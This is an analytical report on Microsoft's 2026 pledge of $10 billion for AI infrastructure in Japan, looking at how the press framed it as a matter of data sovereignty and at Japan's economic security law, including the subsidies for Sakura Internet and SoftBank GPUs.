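# Microsoft's 2026 Japan AI investment as a data sovereignty and economic security strategy

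## What did Microsoft promise Japan in April 2026?

On 3 April 2026, Microsoft announced that it would invest $10 billion (about ¥1.6 trillion) in Japan from 2026 through 2029. The plan covers AI computing infrastructure, cybersecurity and worker training, and Microsoft grouped its commitments under the headings of technology, trust and talent. It tied them to two priorities of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi: growth through investment in advanced technology, and economic security, which means protecting a country from harm or coercion that exploits its supplies, infrastructure or technology.

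Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented the plan to Takaichi in Tokyo the same day during a courtesy call (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026). An AFP photograph carried by Channels TV (2026) shows that other attendees included a vice minister of economy, trade and industry and the presidents of SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, two Japanese companies with which Microsoft wants to offer AI computing. "We are making the biggest investment decision in Japan," Smith told Takaichi, according to Bernama's *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026), which originated with Kyodo News. Takaichi welcomed the plan, partly on grounds of data sovereignty, the principle that a country's own laws govern data created or held there.

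All of these are statements of Microsoft's intent. The company published no year-by-year schedule with them and mentioned no contract with the Japanese government that would require it to invest the full amount.

### The money

Microsoft has not published a split of the $10 billion. Data centers will probably take the largest part, because Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud computing on a global scale. Jiji Press reported in *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* that Microsoft would reinforce its own data centers and work with the two Japanese partners. Microsoft did not say in its announcement whether any of the money goes to those partners. The only other dollar amount it attached to a new commitment is $1 million, for a grant program for researchers in Japan.

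Microsoft (2024) had made an earlier pledge to Japan on 9 April 2024, during then prime minister Fumio Kishida's state visit to Washington. It promised $2.9 billion over two years for cloud and AI infrastructure in Japan. That, too, was its largest investment in the country up to then. Microsoft also promised to train more than 3 million people within three years, open a research laboratory in Tokyo, and work with Japan's Cabinet Secretariat on cybersecurity. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan recorded in *Courtesy call on Prime Minister KISHIDA by Microsoft Vice Chair and President* (2024) that Smith told Kishida about the investment during a visit of about twenty minutes.

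The new pledge is about three and a half times as large as the old one, but the annual rate only roughly doubles. The earlier pledge was $2.9 billion over two years, or $1.45 billion a year. The period of the new $10 billion pledge is uncertain. Kyodo counted the four calendar years from 2026 through 2029, which works out to $2.5 billion a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. In a later Japanese-language document about training for union members, Microsoft described the money as an additional $10 billion over the next three years, which would be about $3.3 billion a year, or 2.3 times the earlier rate.

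The word "additional" in the Japanese wording also suggests that Microsoft was not counting some of the 2024 money twice. Its English announcement leaves that possibility open, because Microsoft wrote only that the new commitments "build on" the 2024 investment. In April 2026 Microsoft reported how many people it had trained since 2024, but not how much of the first pledge of $2.9 billion it had spent or how much computing capacity the money had bought. Readers therefore have little evidence beyond the training figure of how well Microsoft kept its first promise.

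### Technology, trust and talent

Microsoft's most exact commitments are on training. With Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank, it promised to train one million engineers and developers in Japan by 2030, a year after the investment period ends. The courses cover Microsoft's own products: the cloud platform Azure, the AI development service Foundry, the software development site GitHub and the Copilot assistants. Separately, after a pilot that began in October 2025, Microsoft is opening basic AI courses to about 580,000 workers through a labor union for the electrical, electronics and information industries. That figure counts everyone who may take a course, so the number who finish one may be lower.

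The goal of one million is lower than the 3 million set in 2024, but it covers a narrower group, since the earlier program included all kinds of full-time and part-time workers. Microsoft says it passed the earlier goal within two years, reaching more than 3.4 million people. This is the company's own count, and it was published without defining what counts as helping someone "develop AI skills". Microsoft justified doing more by citing a Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry projection that Japan will be short of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040.

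The announcement contains almost no numbers for technology, which presumably accounts for most of the money. Microsoft said it would expand its own infrastructure in Japan, but it did not disclose the sites, opening dates, electrical capacity, or number of chips for the new data centers.

The other large item under this heading is Microsoft's work with SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, Japanese companies that run computing infrastructure in Japan. They would offer customers graphics processing units (GPUs) through Azure. Developers use these chips to train most AI models and then to run them, a step called inference. Chang-Ran Kim of Reuters wrote that the arrangement would let companies and government agencies use Azure while keeping sensitive data in Japan. Microsoft's intended customers include developers of Japanese-language models and makers of robots and precision machinery, who it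 said often need GPUs under domestic management.

This arrangement also lacks a date, and at least half of it was still under discussion. In *当社に関する一部報道について* (2026), a notice to investors about that day's press reports, Sakura Internet said the two companies had begun to study a joint product but had not yet decided anything concrete.

Microsoft also listed two offerings under technology that were already available, both related to control over data. One is Azure Local, which runs Azure software on a customer's own machines. In February 2026, Microsoft had extended it to sites with no connection to the public cloud. The other is an option for business users of GitHub to keep their code stored in Japan.

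The trust heading is mostly about security. Microsoft said it would keep strengthening its cooperation with Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, with the two exchanging threat intelligence to detect and prevent attacks earlier. Microsoft also plans for its Digital Crime Unit, which identifies and takes down the servers and other infrastructure that criminals use, to lead joint work against cybercrime with the National Police Agency. In 2025 the unit, the police agency and the Japan Cybercrime Control Center helped dismantle scam networks that operated out of India.

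None of the security work has a budget, a staff number or a deadline, and much of it continues what Microsoft and the Cabinet Secretariat agreed in 2024. In a headline on its data-center website, Microsoft described the pledge as supporting "AI infrastructure, national security, and human resource development", but its English announcement lists cybersecurity instead of national security. The work is narrower than the headline implies, since the measures Microsoft described are information sharing and police work, and none are military.

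### Which SoftBank?

Microsoft's partner is SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications company. Its president, Junichi Miyakawa, attended the meeting with Takaichi and supplied a statement for Microsoft's announcement. Some early reports confused the company with SoftBank Group Corp., which is listed separately. Jiji named the correct company, but the Kyodo report that Bernama carried named SoftBank Group Corp. and described it as a major investment and technology company.

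SoftBank Group (2026), the partner's parent company, describes itself as an investment holding company with stakes in telecommunications, robotics and AI businesses and a majority of the chip designer Arm. It has very large data-center plans of its own, including 5 gigawatts of AI capacity in France. Readers who confuse the parent with the partner could easily attribute money and computing power from these other projects to the Japanese one.

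### Where data sits, who runs the system, whose law applies

People use "data sovereignty" loosely to cover where data is stored, which law governs it and who can run the machines that hold it. A country can control one of these without controlling the others. Suppose a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots keeps the design files for a new gearbox on Azure.

The manufacturer's first choice is a cloud region, a group of data centers in one area where customers can choose to keep their data and run their computing. Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* explains that each region lies inside a single larger "geography", which is the fixed boundary for data residency. Data residency means storing data within a given country; a stricter form also requires processing it there. If the manufacturer picks a region in Japan, its gearbox files are resident in the ordinary sense. Under the stricter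 form, when an engineer asks an AI model to look for weak points in the drawings, the GPUs that run the model must also be in Japan.

Even ordinary residency has gaps. Microsoft says in *Making your data residency choices easier with Azure* that most Azure services let customers choose where to store their data, but that certain services and regions have exceptions. The manufacturer therefore has to check each service it uses, even after choosing Japan.

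Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* divides everything customers do on Azure into two categories. The company performs a data-plane operation when it opens a drawing or saves a new version, because it is using something that already exists. Creating the storage account goes through the control plane, the software that manages a cloud service, including accounts, permissions, deployment and monitoring. A Microsoft system called Azure Resource Manager handles all of these management requests. It checks who is making each request and then passes it to the service that carries it out.

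As of 2024, Microsoft listed separate control-plane addresses for its US government cloud, a German cloud and the Chinese version of Azure, operated by 21Vianet. Japan was not on the list, so a manufacturer using ordinary Azure there would have sent its management requests to the global address. This is limited evidence, because a web address does not reveal where the computers behind it are, and some of them could be in Japan. Customers can also still read and change their stored data when the control plane is unavailable. But the management system belongs to Microsoft, wherever the manufacturer's gearbox files are stored.

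That brings in operational control, the practical power to run, inspect, change or switch off a computing system. The manufacturer has some of it. It decides which employees may open the drawings, and it can encrypt them with keys that it manages itself. Microsoft has a good deal of the rest, because it runs the data center, writes and updates the software, and can suspend an account. Microsoft does not pretend that residency settles this. In *Digital sovereignty*, Microsoft treats residency, operational controls and technological independence as separate matters, and calls independence the most difficult to achieve. (By "operational controls" it means something narrower than the definition above, chiefly the tools with which customers set rules for their systems and audit them.)

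Japanese law applies to the gearbox files because a Japanese company created them and they are stored in Japan. That is enough for data sovereignty in the strict sense, but other countries' laws can also apply. Microsoft, which runs the system, is an American company. Under the CLOUD Act, a US statute of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft discusses the act in its guidance to customers on data residency.

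A country concerned about economic security worries about losing access to a service as much as about spying. If a dispute between governments forced Microsoft to suspend the manufacturer's account, the factory might have to stop work even though nobody had copied the drawings or moved them out of Japan.

The official Japanese definition is much broader. *Japan integrated economic security into its new National Security Strategy*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, quotes the December 2022 strategy, which defines economic security as securing national interests such as peace and prosperity "by carrying out economic measures". That could describe almost any trade or industrial policy. The institute also notes that the Economic Security Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2022, does not define the term. The act's contents are a better guide to what the government has in mind. In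 the English text from Japanese Law Translation, its chapters cover critical products, essential infrastructure services, critical technologies and the secrecy of certain patents.

Under Microsoft's planned work with SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, the gearbox manufacturer could run its AI checks on Sakura's GPUs, which its engineers would still reach through Azure. A Japanese company would then operate the machines that do the calculation. The files would be no more resident in Japan than before, but some operational control would pass from Microsoft to Sakura. How much would depend on technical terms that the two companies had not settled in April 2026.

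## How did foreign press and analysts read the pledge?

Reporters had to explain the plan on the day Microsoft announced it, before Microsoft and Sakura had worked out how a joint GPU service would run. Many foreign outlets wrote that the plan would keep Japanese data, or its processing, inside Japan. Others wrote about data-center growth and competition between cloud companies, and barely mentioned sovereignty. Most outlets relied on Microsoft's announcement, a few remarks by Takaichi and Smith, and each other's reports.

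### What the news agencies wrote

Kyodo and Jiji, two Japanese news agencies, supplied much of the wording that foreign outlets carried. Kyodo's report, which Bernama ran in Malaysia, described the pledge's purpose as reinforcing infrastructure for AI and cloud computing. It mentioned sovereignty further down, in a remark by Takaichi.

Jiji Press published two versions of the story on 3 April that differ on the investment's purpose. The shorter, *Microsoft to Invest 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026), says the money is for more computing capacity and closer cooperation on cybersecurity. The fuller version, *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan*, opens almost identically but adds that the capacity is being expanded "so important data can be kept under domestic management", without attributing this reason to anyone. The Italian agency Adnkronos carried both versions. In Vietnam, Tuoi Tre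 News' *Microsoft to invest $10bn in Japan* (2026) used the text without the phrase, while The Nation in Thailand used the text with it, so their readers got different accounts of the plan's purpose.

Jiji's phrase seems to condense a sentence in the announcement, where Microsoft wrote that demanding AI work often requires GPUs "managed by domestic operators, with data remaining in Japan". Microsoft described Japanese companies managing the chips, but Jiji's phrase seems to make the larger claim that they manage the data as well.

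Reuters was more careful about attribution. Kim led with AI infrastructure and cybersecurity, and attributed the point about keeping sensitive data in Japan to Microsoft. The story does not directly quote Takaichi or Smith. In Malaysia, The Star ran the Reuters story under the headline *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI and cyber defence* (2026), which does not mention data.

Kim also wrote that, according to Microsoft's statement, the plan fits Takaichi's goal of growth through strategic technologies "while safeguarding national security". Microsoft's English announcement uses "economic security" instead. The difference most likely comes from translation. The Japanese term for economic security contains *anzen hoshō*, the ordinary term for national security, so dropping "economic" makes trade and industrial policy sound military. The headline on Microsoft's data-center site,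 which also reads like a translation, uses "national security" too and includes a promise to strengthen Japan's "national power".

Other signs also suggest that reporters used a Japanese text. AFP quoted Smith as calling the investment a "response to Japan's growing need for cloud and AI services", whereas in the English announcement he says it will help Microsoft meet growing demand. The regulatory news service MLex attached Microsoft's statement in Japanese to its summary, *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI infrastructure* (2026). Small mismatches between the agencies' stories and the English announcement are therefore weak evidence that a reporter made something up.

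Seo (2026), Tokyo correspondent for South Korea's Financial News, wrote in *Microsoft to invest 15 trillion won in Japan* that Microsoft meant to create an advanced environment for developing AI "while keeping data within Japan". Seo credited the Japanese broadcaster NHK for the account of Smith's presentation to Takaichi, but gave no source for the statement that the Japanese government was trying to foster homegrown AI built on secure and well-managed data. This is a reasonable account of Japanese policy, but Seo offered no evidence that the policy led Microsoft to invest.

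### What Takaichi said

Takaichi's remarks are the most important source of the sovereignty reading, and they reached foreign readers in several forms.

The longest comment is Takaichi's written statement in Microsoft's announcement. She starts with economic growth, saying that she wants to raise domestic investment and strengthen Japan's long-term growth potential, and is therefore pleased that Microsoft is making its largest-ever investment in the country. She then turns to the GPUs that Sakura Internet and SoftBank would provide to cloud users. Being able to use them is "also highly significant", she says, "particularly from the perspective of safeguarding data sovereignty".

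In the written statement, she connects sovereignty to the two partners' GPUs but not to Microsoft's own data centers, where most of the money will probably go.

Reports of what she said in the meeting are less precise. A Kyodo report carried by Bernama said she called the plan "very meaningful" for Japan's data sovereignty, which ties all $10 billion to data sovereignty. Seo quoted her as calling the proposal meaningful for Japan's potential growth, data sovereignty and the competitiveness of its workers. *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* reports only that she was delighted by the size of the investment, according to an official with access to the meeting. In its English record of the visit, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan includes none of her words.

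Kyodo's account may still be accurate. Takaichi may well have spoken more generally in the room than her staff wrote, and every English version is a translation. But the written statement is the better guide to what she meant, because it names the part of the plan that she thought would protect sovereignty.

Kyodo followed Takaichi's remark with a strict definition of data sovereignty, which concerns only whose laws apply to the data. There is no sign that Takaichi supplied this definition, and it fits her written statement badly. Under Kyodo's definition, it makes no difference who owns the GPUs, and a Japanese company that kept its files in one of Azure's Japanese regions already had data sovereignty before Microsoft's pledge. If the partners' GPUs are "highly significant" for sovereignty, then Takaichi presumably also cared about operational control, meaning who runs the machines, which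 Kyodo's definition leaves out.

### What Microsoft claimed

Microsoft encouraged reporters to connect the pledge to security by writing that each commitment "maps directly to Japan's growth and economic security priorities". The company was describing its own investment in its host government's terms. Its announcement does not list those priorities or match each one to a commitment.

Where Microsoft gave details, it tied economic security to sharing cyber threat intelligence with national institutions and to AI and cybersecurity training in Kyushu. It called the southern island Japan's main semiconductor hub, and it is joining a consortium there that trains workers for the chip industry. For the GPU service, it made a commercial argument instead, saying that some customers need domestic operators and want their data to stay in Japan.

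The word "sovereignty" occurs only twice in the English announcement, once each in statements by Takaichi and Junichi Miyakawa of SoftBank Corp. Miyakawa said customers would be able to use AI with confidence even where they need a high level of "confidentiality and data sovereignty". Microsoft's own sentences refer to "data residency", "governance" and "Japan's terms". This may be deliberate, because Microsoft can promise to store a file in Japan but not that only Japanese law will apply to it.

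SoftBank had commercial reasons to like the phrase "data sovereignty". On 16 April, less than two weeks after the pledge, SoftBank (2026) announced generative AI services for companies and local governments that want "AI adoption with data sovereignty". The services run Sarashina, a Japanese language model, on a SoftBank cloud platform that uses Alloy software from Oracle, an American company like Microsoft. In Japan, the phrase was thus also a sales term for American cloud technology run by a Japanese company, and SoftBank had more than one such offering.

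Microsoft uses the word "sovereignty" rather differently. *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company's responsible-AI leadership, speaking at the 2026 AI for Good summit, described AI sovereignty as giving priority to local languages, culture and values, and argued against building isolated national alternatives. A model good at Japanese might meet that description while running on Microsoft's machines in another country. Chang, writing from Taipei for the technology newspaper DigiTimes, paired these remarks with a warning from Stanford about American jurisdiction.

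### How the claim grew in paraphrase

Other outlets then rewrote all this, and the claim tended to get stronger each time.

Microsoft wrote that "data residency remains in Japan". The Decoder's *Microsoft is betting $10 billion on Japan's AI future*, a European summary, described a service "with all data staying in Japan". Microsoft had not written "all", and its guidance to Azure customers allows exceptions to residency.

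Kim had written that companies and government agencies could "keep" sensitive data in Japan while using Azure. *Microsoft Unveils $10B Plan to Scale AI, Cloud, and Cybersecurity in Japan* (2026), from the American trade site eWeek, said they could "process sensitive data domestically". Microsoft's English announcement does not mention government agencies as customers for the GPU service, so eWeek probably took the sentence from Reuters and changed the verb. The new wording is not wrong, since Jiji had also reported that Azure users would be able to complete their processing on the partners' machines. But eWeek also wrote that Microsoft said the partnerships addressed "data sovereignty concerns", a phrase that does not appear in the English announcement.

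Among news stories, *Microsoft to invest $10 bn for Japan AI data centres* in Bahrain's Daily Tribune went furthest. It says the plan serves Japan's goal of "technological sovereignty", though Takaichi had spoken only of data. The term usually means a country's control over the technology itself, so it is a strange description of a plan to sell more computing through an American company's cloud.

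Many sites interpret the pledge as a matter of sovereignty, but they largely repeat a few sentences from Takaichi, Miyakawa and Microsoft, so their number does not show broad agreement. Jiji's line about domestic management may be an exception if its reporters got it from an official, but they gave no source.

### Analysts who went further

Some writers offered their own views. In a passage labeled separately from the news, the trade publication Converge Digest argued that the plan belongs to a "broader shift toward sovereign AI infrastructure", in which global cloud companies work with domestic operators to satisfy regulators and data residency rules. It saw parallels in Europe and the Middle East.

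The comparison is plausible, but Converge Digest named no European or Middle Eastern project, and no Japanese regulation that requires domestic operators. Microsoft claimed only that some customers "often require" them. If regulation drives the demand, customers have to pay for domestic operation whatever it costs, but if they only prefer it, they may drop it if the Japanese service turns out to be more expensive or slower than ordinary Azure.

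Philbert Shih of Structure Research, a firm that studies data centers and cloud providers, described the plan more narrowly. In the headline of *Microsoft planning $10b investment in Japan*, Shih (2026) wrote that it "includes support for localized computing" through the two partners. This wording presents local computing as one part of the plan, which is close to what Takaichi wrote.

The most useful independent detail came from the consultancy Shulman Advisory, whose *Japan Data Center Update 14* (2026) described the partnership as a way to build domestic data infrastructure for AI. It noted that SoftBank has built data centers mainly for its own AI projects, though it may open them to wider use. Sakura provides a "Government Cloud", a shared platform for national and local government systems, which makes it a natural partner for a company that wants Japanese customers with sensitive data.

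The boldest claims about the pledge had the least evidence behind them. The market-news site AllMind ran an unsigned analysis under *Microsoft to invest $10 bln in Japan data centres, Nikkei reports*. It predicted that profits would move from general cloud services to "sovereign" ones and that companies combining cloud, local partners and hardware could charge more, but it gave no figures for prices or margins. AlgeriaTech News concluded that nations must host computing at home to compete in AI, which one company's investment cannot establish. It also called the pledge Microsoft's largest commitment to a single Asian country, although Microsoft had promised India $17.5 billion in December 2025.

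A later Bloomberg story about Sakura, carried by The Edge Singapore, states the strategic idea better. It reported that countries including Japan see control over chips, data centers and AI models as directly related to national resilience, in a field where American and Chinese technology dominates. The remark was about government thinking in general, not the April pledge, and it fits the pledge poorly because Microsoft is one of the dominant American companies.

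### Growth, rivals and electricity

Several outlets gave the pledge a plainer business reading, and it deserves at least as much weight.

AFP presented the investment as part of a rush to build data centers in Asia. It cited Smith's remark about growing need as the motive and did not mention sovereignty. It reported that Japan has little space for data centers and relatively expensive electricity, and that people elsewhere in the region worry about the strain on power grids and water supplies. It also noted that Microsoft had announced more than $1 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure in Thailand three days earlier. The report appeared in Hong Kong and, through Channels TV, in Nigeria, so many readers learned of the pledge without hearing of its connection to data sovereignty.

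Bloomberg stressed Microsoft's competition with Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent), its expansion across Asia, and the risk from energy supply. eWeek read the pledge in terms of both this rivalry and sovereignty. It said Amazon and Google were seeking to expand their own AI infrastructure, and saw Microsoft's investments in Singapore and Thailand as signs of a regional strategy.

Microsoft's similar investment in Thailand the same week is decent evidence for the business reading, since one would not expect it if Japan's security policy were the main reason for the money. Competition and customer demand explain why Microsoft would spend $10 billion in Japan, but concern about sovereignty helps explain why it brought in Sakura and SoftBank when it could have offered only its own GPUs, and why Takaichi singled out the two companies.

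Even among Japanese politicians, praise for the plan was not always about sovereignty. Takuya Hirai, who chairs a policy council's headquarters for promoting a digital society, also contributed a statement to Microsoft's announcement. He welcomed the investment for Japan's growth and international competitiveness, and looked forward to more cooperation between Japan and the United States. His chief worry was probably not reliance on American technology.

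### Who reported the eastern and western sites, and the AI agents?

According to one account of the plan, Microsoft would expand its hubs in eastern and western Japan to meet demand from AI agents, which are systems that call models and software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Microsoft's English announcement does not cite either the two areas or agents as reasons for the investment.

Shulman Advisory reported on 14 April that Microsoft would add semiconductors and other AI equipment at facilities in eastern and western Japan, but did not mention AI agents. The summary on AllMind, whose headline credits the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, does list "support for autonomous AI workloads" among the plan's aims, but does not say where in Japan.

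AllMind and Shulman Advisory each call the plan one of the largest data-center investments in Japan by a foreign company, and each singles out Hitachi among the training partners. Both accounts probably draw on Nikkei. *Microsoft (MSFT) President Smith met with Japanese PM Takaichi on Friday*, from the market newswire Newsquawk, credits Nikkei with the news that Microsoft would put $10 billion into Japanese data centers by 2029.

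If so, Nikkei strongly influenced how the pledge was read abroad. AllMind's summary defines data sovereignty as "keeping processing in Japan", which is the stricter form of residency and goes beyond Kyodo's definition. But the summary is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of what Nikkei wrote and weaker evidence of Microsoft's motives. The expansion at existing sites is plausible even without the summary, since Microsoft had said it would enlarge its infrastructure in Japan. The link to agents is best treated as a lead from Nikkei's reporting, not as something Microsoft announced.

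### The jump in Sakura's shares

Investors reacted at once, lifting Sakura Internet's shares by as much as 20.27% on 3 April, to 2,967 yen, according to Telecom Live's *Japan’s Sakura Internet stock price jumps 20%* (2026). AllMind's *Japan's Sakura Internet jumps 20%* reported much smaller rises of 1.02% for SoftBank Corp. and 0.22% for its parent, SoftBank Group.

The 20% rise was the largest the Tokyo Stock Exchange allowed that day, so it does not show how much further buyers would have pushed the price. The shares rose 20.27% to a high of 2,967 yen, which means they had closed the day before at about 2,467 yen and gained 500 yen. That is the daily limit for a share that starts between 2,000 and 3,000 yen.

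The jump does show that investors had not expected the news and thought it good for Sakura's profits. SoftBank's shares moved less, which makes sense because SoftBank is far larger and the same amount of business would change its profits much less. Investors may also have liked that Microsoft had in effect told its Japanese customers that Sakura's GPUs were good enough to sell through Azure.

The rise in Sakura's share price is not evidence that a deal existed. Telecom Live wrote only that Microsoft had begun discussions with the two companies, and Sakura told its investors that day that it had decided nothing concrete. The rise doesn't support the sovereignty reading either, because shareholders gain if Sakura rents out more GPUs, whether or not Japan ends up with more control over its data. Sakura's shares also move considerably on other news. The later Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore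 described a jump of as much as 7.5% in one day, amid reports of heavy spending on new data centers.

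## Why does Japan treat digital infrastructure as a national security asset?

The Japanese government agreed to help pay for Sakura Internet's GPUs before Microsoft proposed to offer them through Azure. The funding came under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which also subsidizes makers of antibiotics, fertilizer and batteries. The government now regards computing as something Japan must not lose, which helps explain Takaichi's remark about data sovereignty.

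### From rare earths to computing

Nippon Ishin no Kai, a partner in Takaichi's coalition, traces the policy to 2010, when a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships near the Senkaku Islands. The dispute exposed Japan's dependence on China for rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets, and the government then looked for other suppliers. In *経済安全保障法制に関する提言* (2026), its proposals to the minister for economic security, the party complained that dependence on China had since grown again. The party was arguing for a tougher law, so it had reason to stress the failure.

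The government's aims have broadened since then. It wants Japan to rely less on other countries, to have them rely more on Japan, and to keep international trade governed by rules. In January 2026, an expert panel that advises the government on economic security law applied the first two aims to technology in its recommendations, *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026). The panel listed twelve fields of technology that matter for economic security, three of them digital: cybersecurity and digital systems, AI and robotics, and semiconductors and communications. It expects AI to affect every aspect of Japan's national strength, from defense to industry.

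For technologies in which Japan already depends on other countries, the panel recommended regaining autonomy through means such as cooperation with like-minded countries. It objected to "excessive" dependence, so Japan can buy computing from an American company without contradicting its own policy, though how much dependence is excessive remains a matter of judgment.

### What the act lets the government do

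The act's provisions on critical supplies matter most for computing. The cabinet can designate a product if people's survival, daily life or the economy depends on it, Japan relies or may come to rely too heavily on outside sources for it, and someone outside the country could plausibly cut off the supply. Companies can then apply for money to expand production, hold stocks or develop substitutes. By late December 2025, the government had designated 16 products, budgeted about ¥2.55 trillion and approved 135 company plans, with subsidies totaling up to ¥1.44 trillion.

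If companies cannot secure a supply, the government may also buy a factory and hire a company to run it until the trouble passes. It did not issue the orders needed to use this power until 2025.

Another part concerns essential services, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Large operators that the government has designated must notify their ministry before they install critical equipment or hire a contractor to maintain it. The ministry checks who will supply and maintain the equipment, because a hostile country could use either role to disrupt the service. It can recommend or order changes. Operators filed 972 notifications from May 2024, when screening began, to March 2025. By July 2025 the system covered 257 operators in 15 sectors.

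According to the panel, ministries have used these reviews to press operators about safeguards such as who can enter the sites where suppliers develop equipment, who can log in to the systems, and whether they use anti-malware software. Cloud computing is not a sector of its own, but a cloud company becomes relevant when a bank or a power company moves critical equipment onto its servers, which the panel noted is happening more often.

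The remaining two parts have less to do with Microsoft. One supports research on critical technologies through a ¥500 billion program, which had accepted 121 proposals by the end of 2025. The other lets the government keep a patent application unpublished if the invention could endanger security, and restricts inventors from filing such applications abroad. Officials had reviewed 90 applications by March 2025.

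### How a subsidy reaches Sakura

The government designated "cloud programs" among the first eleven products in December 2022. It used that name because this part of the act covers goods, and the act counts software as a good. This gave the government a way to support cloud computing, and with it GPUs.

After a product is designated, the responsible minister (for cloud programs, the minister of economy, trade and industry) publishes a policy with goals for it. A company then submits a supply plan to the ministry, and if the minister approves it, the company can receive a subsidy up to a stated maximum. The company must report its progress each year, and the ministry and the Cabinet Office check the report. In an October 2025 review of the whole scheme, officials judged that more than half of the designated products were on course to meet their goals.

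In *SAKURA no REPORT 2025* (2025), Sakura said it planned to invest ¥113 billion through fiscal 2030 and expected half of that, ¥56.5 billion, to come from the ministry's cloud program. The expected subsidy is about 1.8 times the company's total sales of ¥31.4 billion in the year to March 2025. Its sales of GPU computing were ¥6.3 billion that year, up from about ¥200 million the year before.

Sakura has to fund the other half itself. It borrowed money for GPU equipment and issued new shares to keep its finances sound. If customers rent fewer GPUs than it expects, the subsidy will not cover the shortfall. The program therefore lowers the cost of Sakura's investment but leaves it with much of the commercial risk.

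The ministry also approved SoftBank Corp.'s AI computing platform as a cloud program. SoftBank (2025) reported the approval when it opened the platform in December 2025, but did not give the amount of support. SoftBank plans to use the platform's GPUs within its own group and rent them to other companies and research institutions. The Japanese state was thus already supporting both partners' AI computing when Microsoft chose them.

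The government has since required companies seeking funding for some products to take steps to prevent their core technology from leaking. The condition applies to machine tools and industrial robots, aircraft parts, semiconductors, batteries and advanced electronic components, but not to cloud programs. It is meant to protect technology in which Japan leads, and Japan is trying to catch up in cloud computing.

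If the planned joint service uses these GPUs, Azure customers will run their AI on machines that Japanese taxpayers helped to buy. The government justified the subsidy by citing Japan's dependence on outside suppliers, and customers who reach Sakura's GPUs only through Azure still depend on an outside supplier. One could still see this as a success, since the GPUs would be in Japan, have customers and remain under a Japanese company's management.

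### The Government Cloud

The state also supports domestic computing as a customer. The Digital Agency, which manages the government's computer systems, chooses the providers for the shared Government Cloud. In November 2023 it selected Sakura, the only Japanese company chosen, on condition that it meet every technical requirement by the end of fiscal 2025 (March 2026).

Sakura met the deadline with a few days to spare. The agency formally accepted it on 27 March 2026, a week before Microsoft's pledge, according to a newsletter from NETASSIST (2026), a company that sells services based on Sakura's cloud. Sakura joined Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds the government could already use.

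Foreign companies probably qualified first because they already had most of what the agency wanted. In its report, Sakura described strict standards for security and reliability, and a company-wide effort to develop the functions it still needed. Its government team began with three people, and the company later had to recruit engineering managers because its development staff had grown faster than the number of people able to lead them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had spent years building many cloud functions for customers around the world, so a long list of technical requirements suited them.

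The Digital Agency conditionally accepted Sakura's product and gave the company more than two years to finish it, though it did not exclude foreign companies to help Sakura. The conditional acceptance had commercial value long before the product was ready. Future Spirits, which resells Sakura's services, said in an interview for Sakura's report that the acceptance was a major reason for becoming a partner.

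Some public bodies prefer Sakura for reasons other than national security. A manager at Japan Business Systems, another reseller, told Sakura that its main attraction was that its price does not change with the exchange rate. Local governments have strict annual budgets, so it is hard for them to plan for a foreign service whose price rises when the yen falls. He also said that customers feel somewhat less worried about leaks with a domestic service, but that is not evidence that the service is more secure.

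In 2026, Japan's Digital Agency planned to test AI models on Sakura's cloud, and called this the first official use of that cloud within the Government Cloud. According to the agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, three Japanese models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks would run there. Civil servants would compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and choose the better one. The tests were to run from September to November, as part of a larger pilot of government AI for 180,000 employees.

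Besides providing safe AI for civil servants, the agency said it wanted to create "a steady demand for domestic AI by using government procurement", which it connected to Japan's technological independence. But a three-month comparison of chat models is a small order. Its results were meant to guide government purchases starting in the next fiscal year, and those purchases will be better evidence of how much demand the state creates.

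### Takaichi's case

Takaichi told her ministers to revise the act on 7 November 2025, soon after she took office. She promised "bold investments for crisis management" that would also bring strong growth, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan's Takaichi Orders Study to Revise Economic Security Law*. The idea is that spending on what Japan would need in a crisis can make the country richer before one happens. This is why she could welcome Microsoft's pledge as good for both growth and data sovereignty in the same statement.

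The revision was only partly Takaichi's initiative, since the original act called for a government review after three years. The lawyers Matsumoto, Suzuki and Ishikawa (2025) note in *経済安全保障推進法の2026年以降改正に向けた動向* that in June 2025, before she became prime minister, the cabinet had already promised a prompt review.

Loss of supply is one of several worries for Japan's government. *Japan to Promote Economic Security-Linked Biz Projects Abroad* (Jiji, 2026) lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's growing economic coercion and the race to develop AI among the reasons for revising the law. During the 2026 debates, members of parliament also worried that the situation in the Middle East would cause shortages of naphtha, a raw material for plastics.

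The panel's clearest example for digital infrastructure is undersea cables. After the invasion of Ukraine, a series of cables broke in the Baltic Sea, and the panel saw a growing risk that people would damage cables. A country that owns plenty of cable may still be unable to restore its connection if it depends on foreign companies to lay it. Under the old act, the government could support the supply of cable, but reliance on foreign companies to lay the cable was not grounds for designating a product. The 2026 revision closes this gap for services indispensable to a critical product, and the panel also mentioned satellite launches.

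Cyberattacks have probably changed the law most directly. In July 2023 an attack hit the port of Nagoya, and in 2024 parliament added port transport to the sectors subject to screening. The 2026 revision was the law's first large one, though Jiji described it as the first. In May 2025 parliament passed a separate law under which infrastructure operators and the government share more information about attacks.

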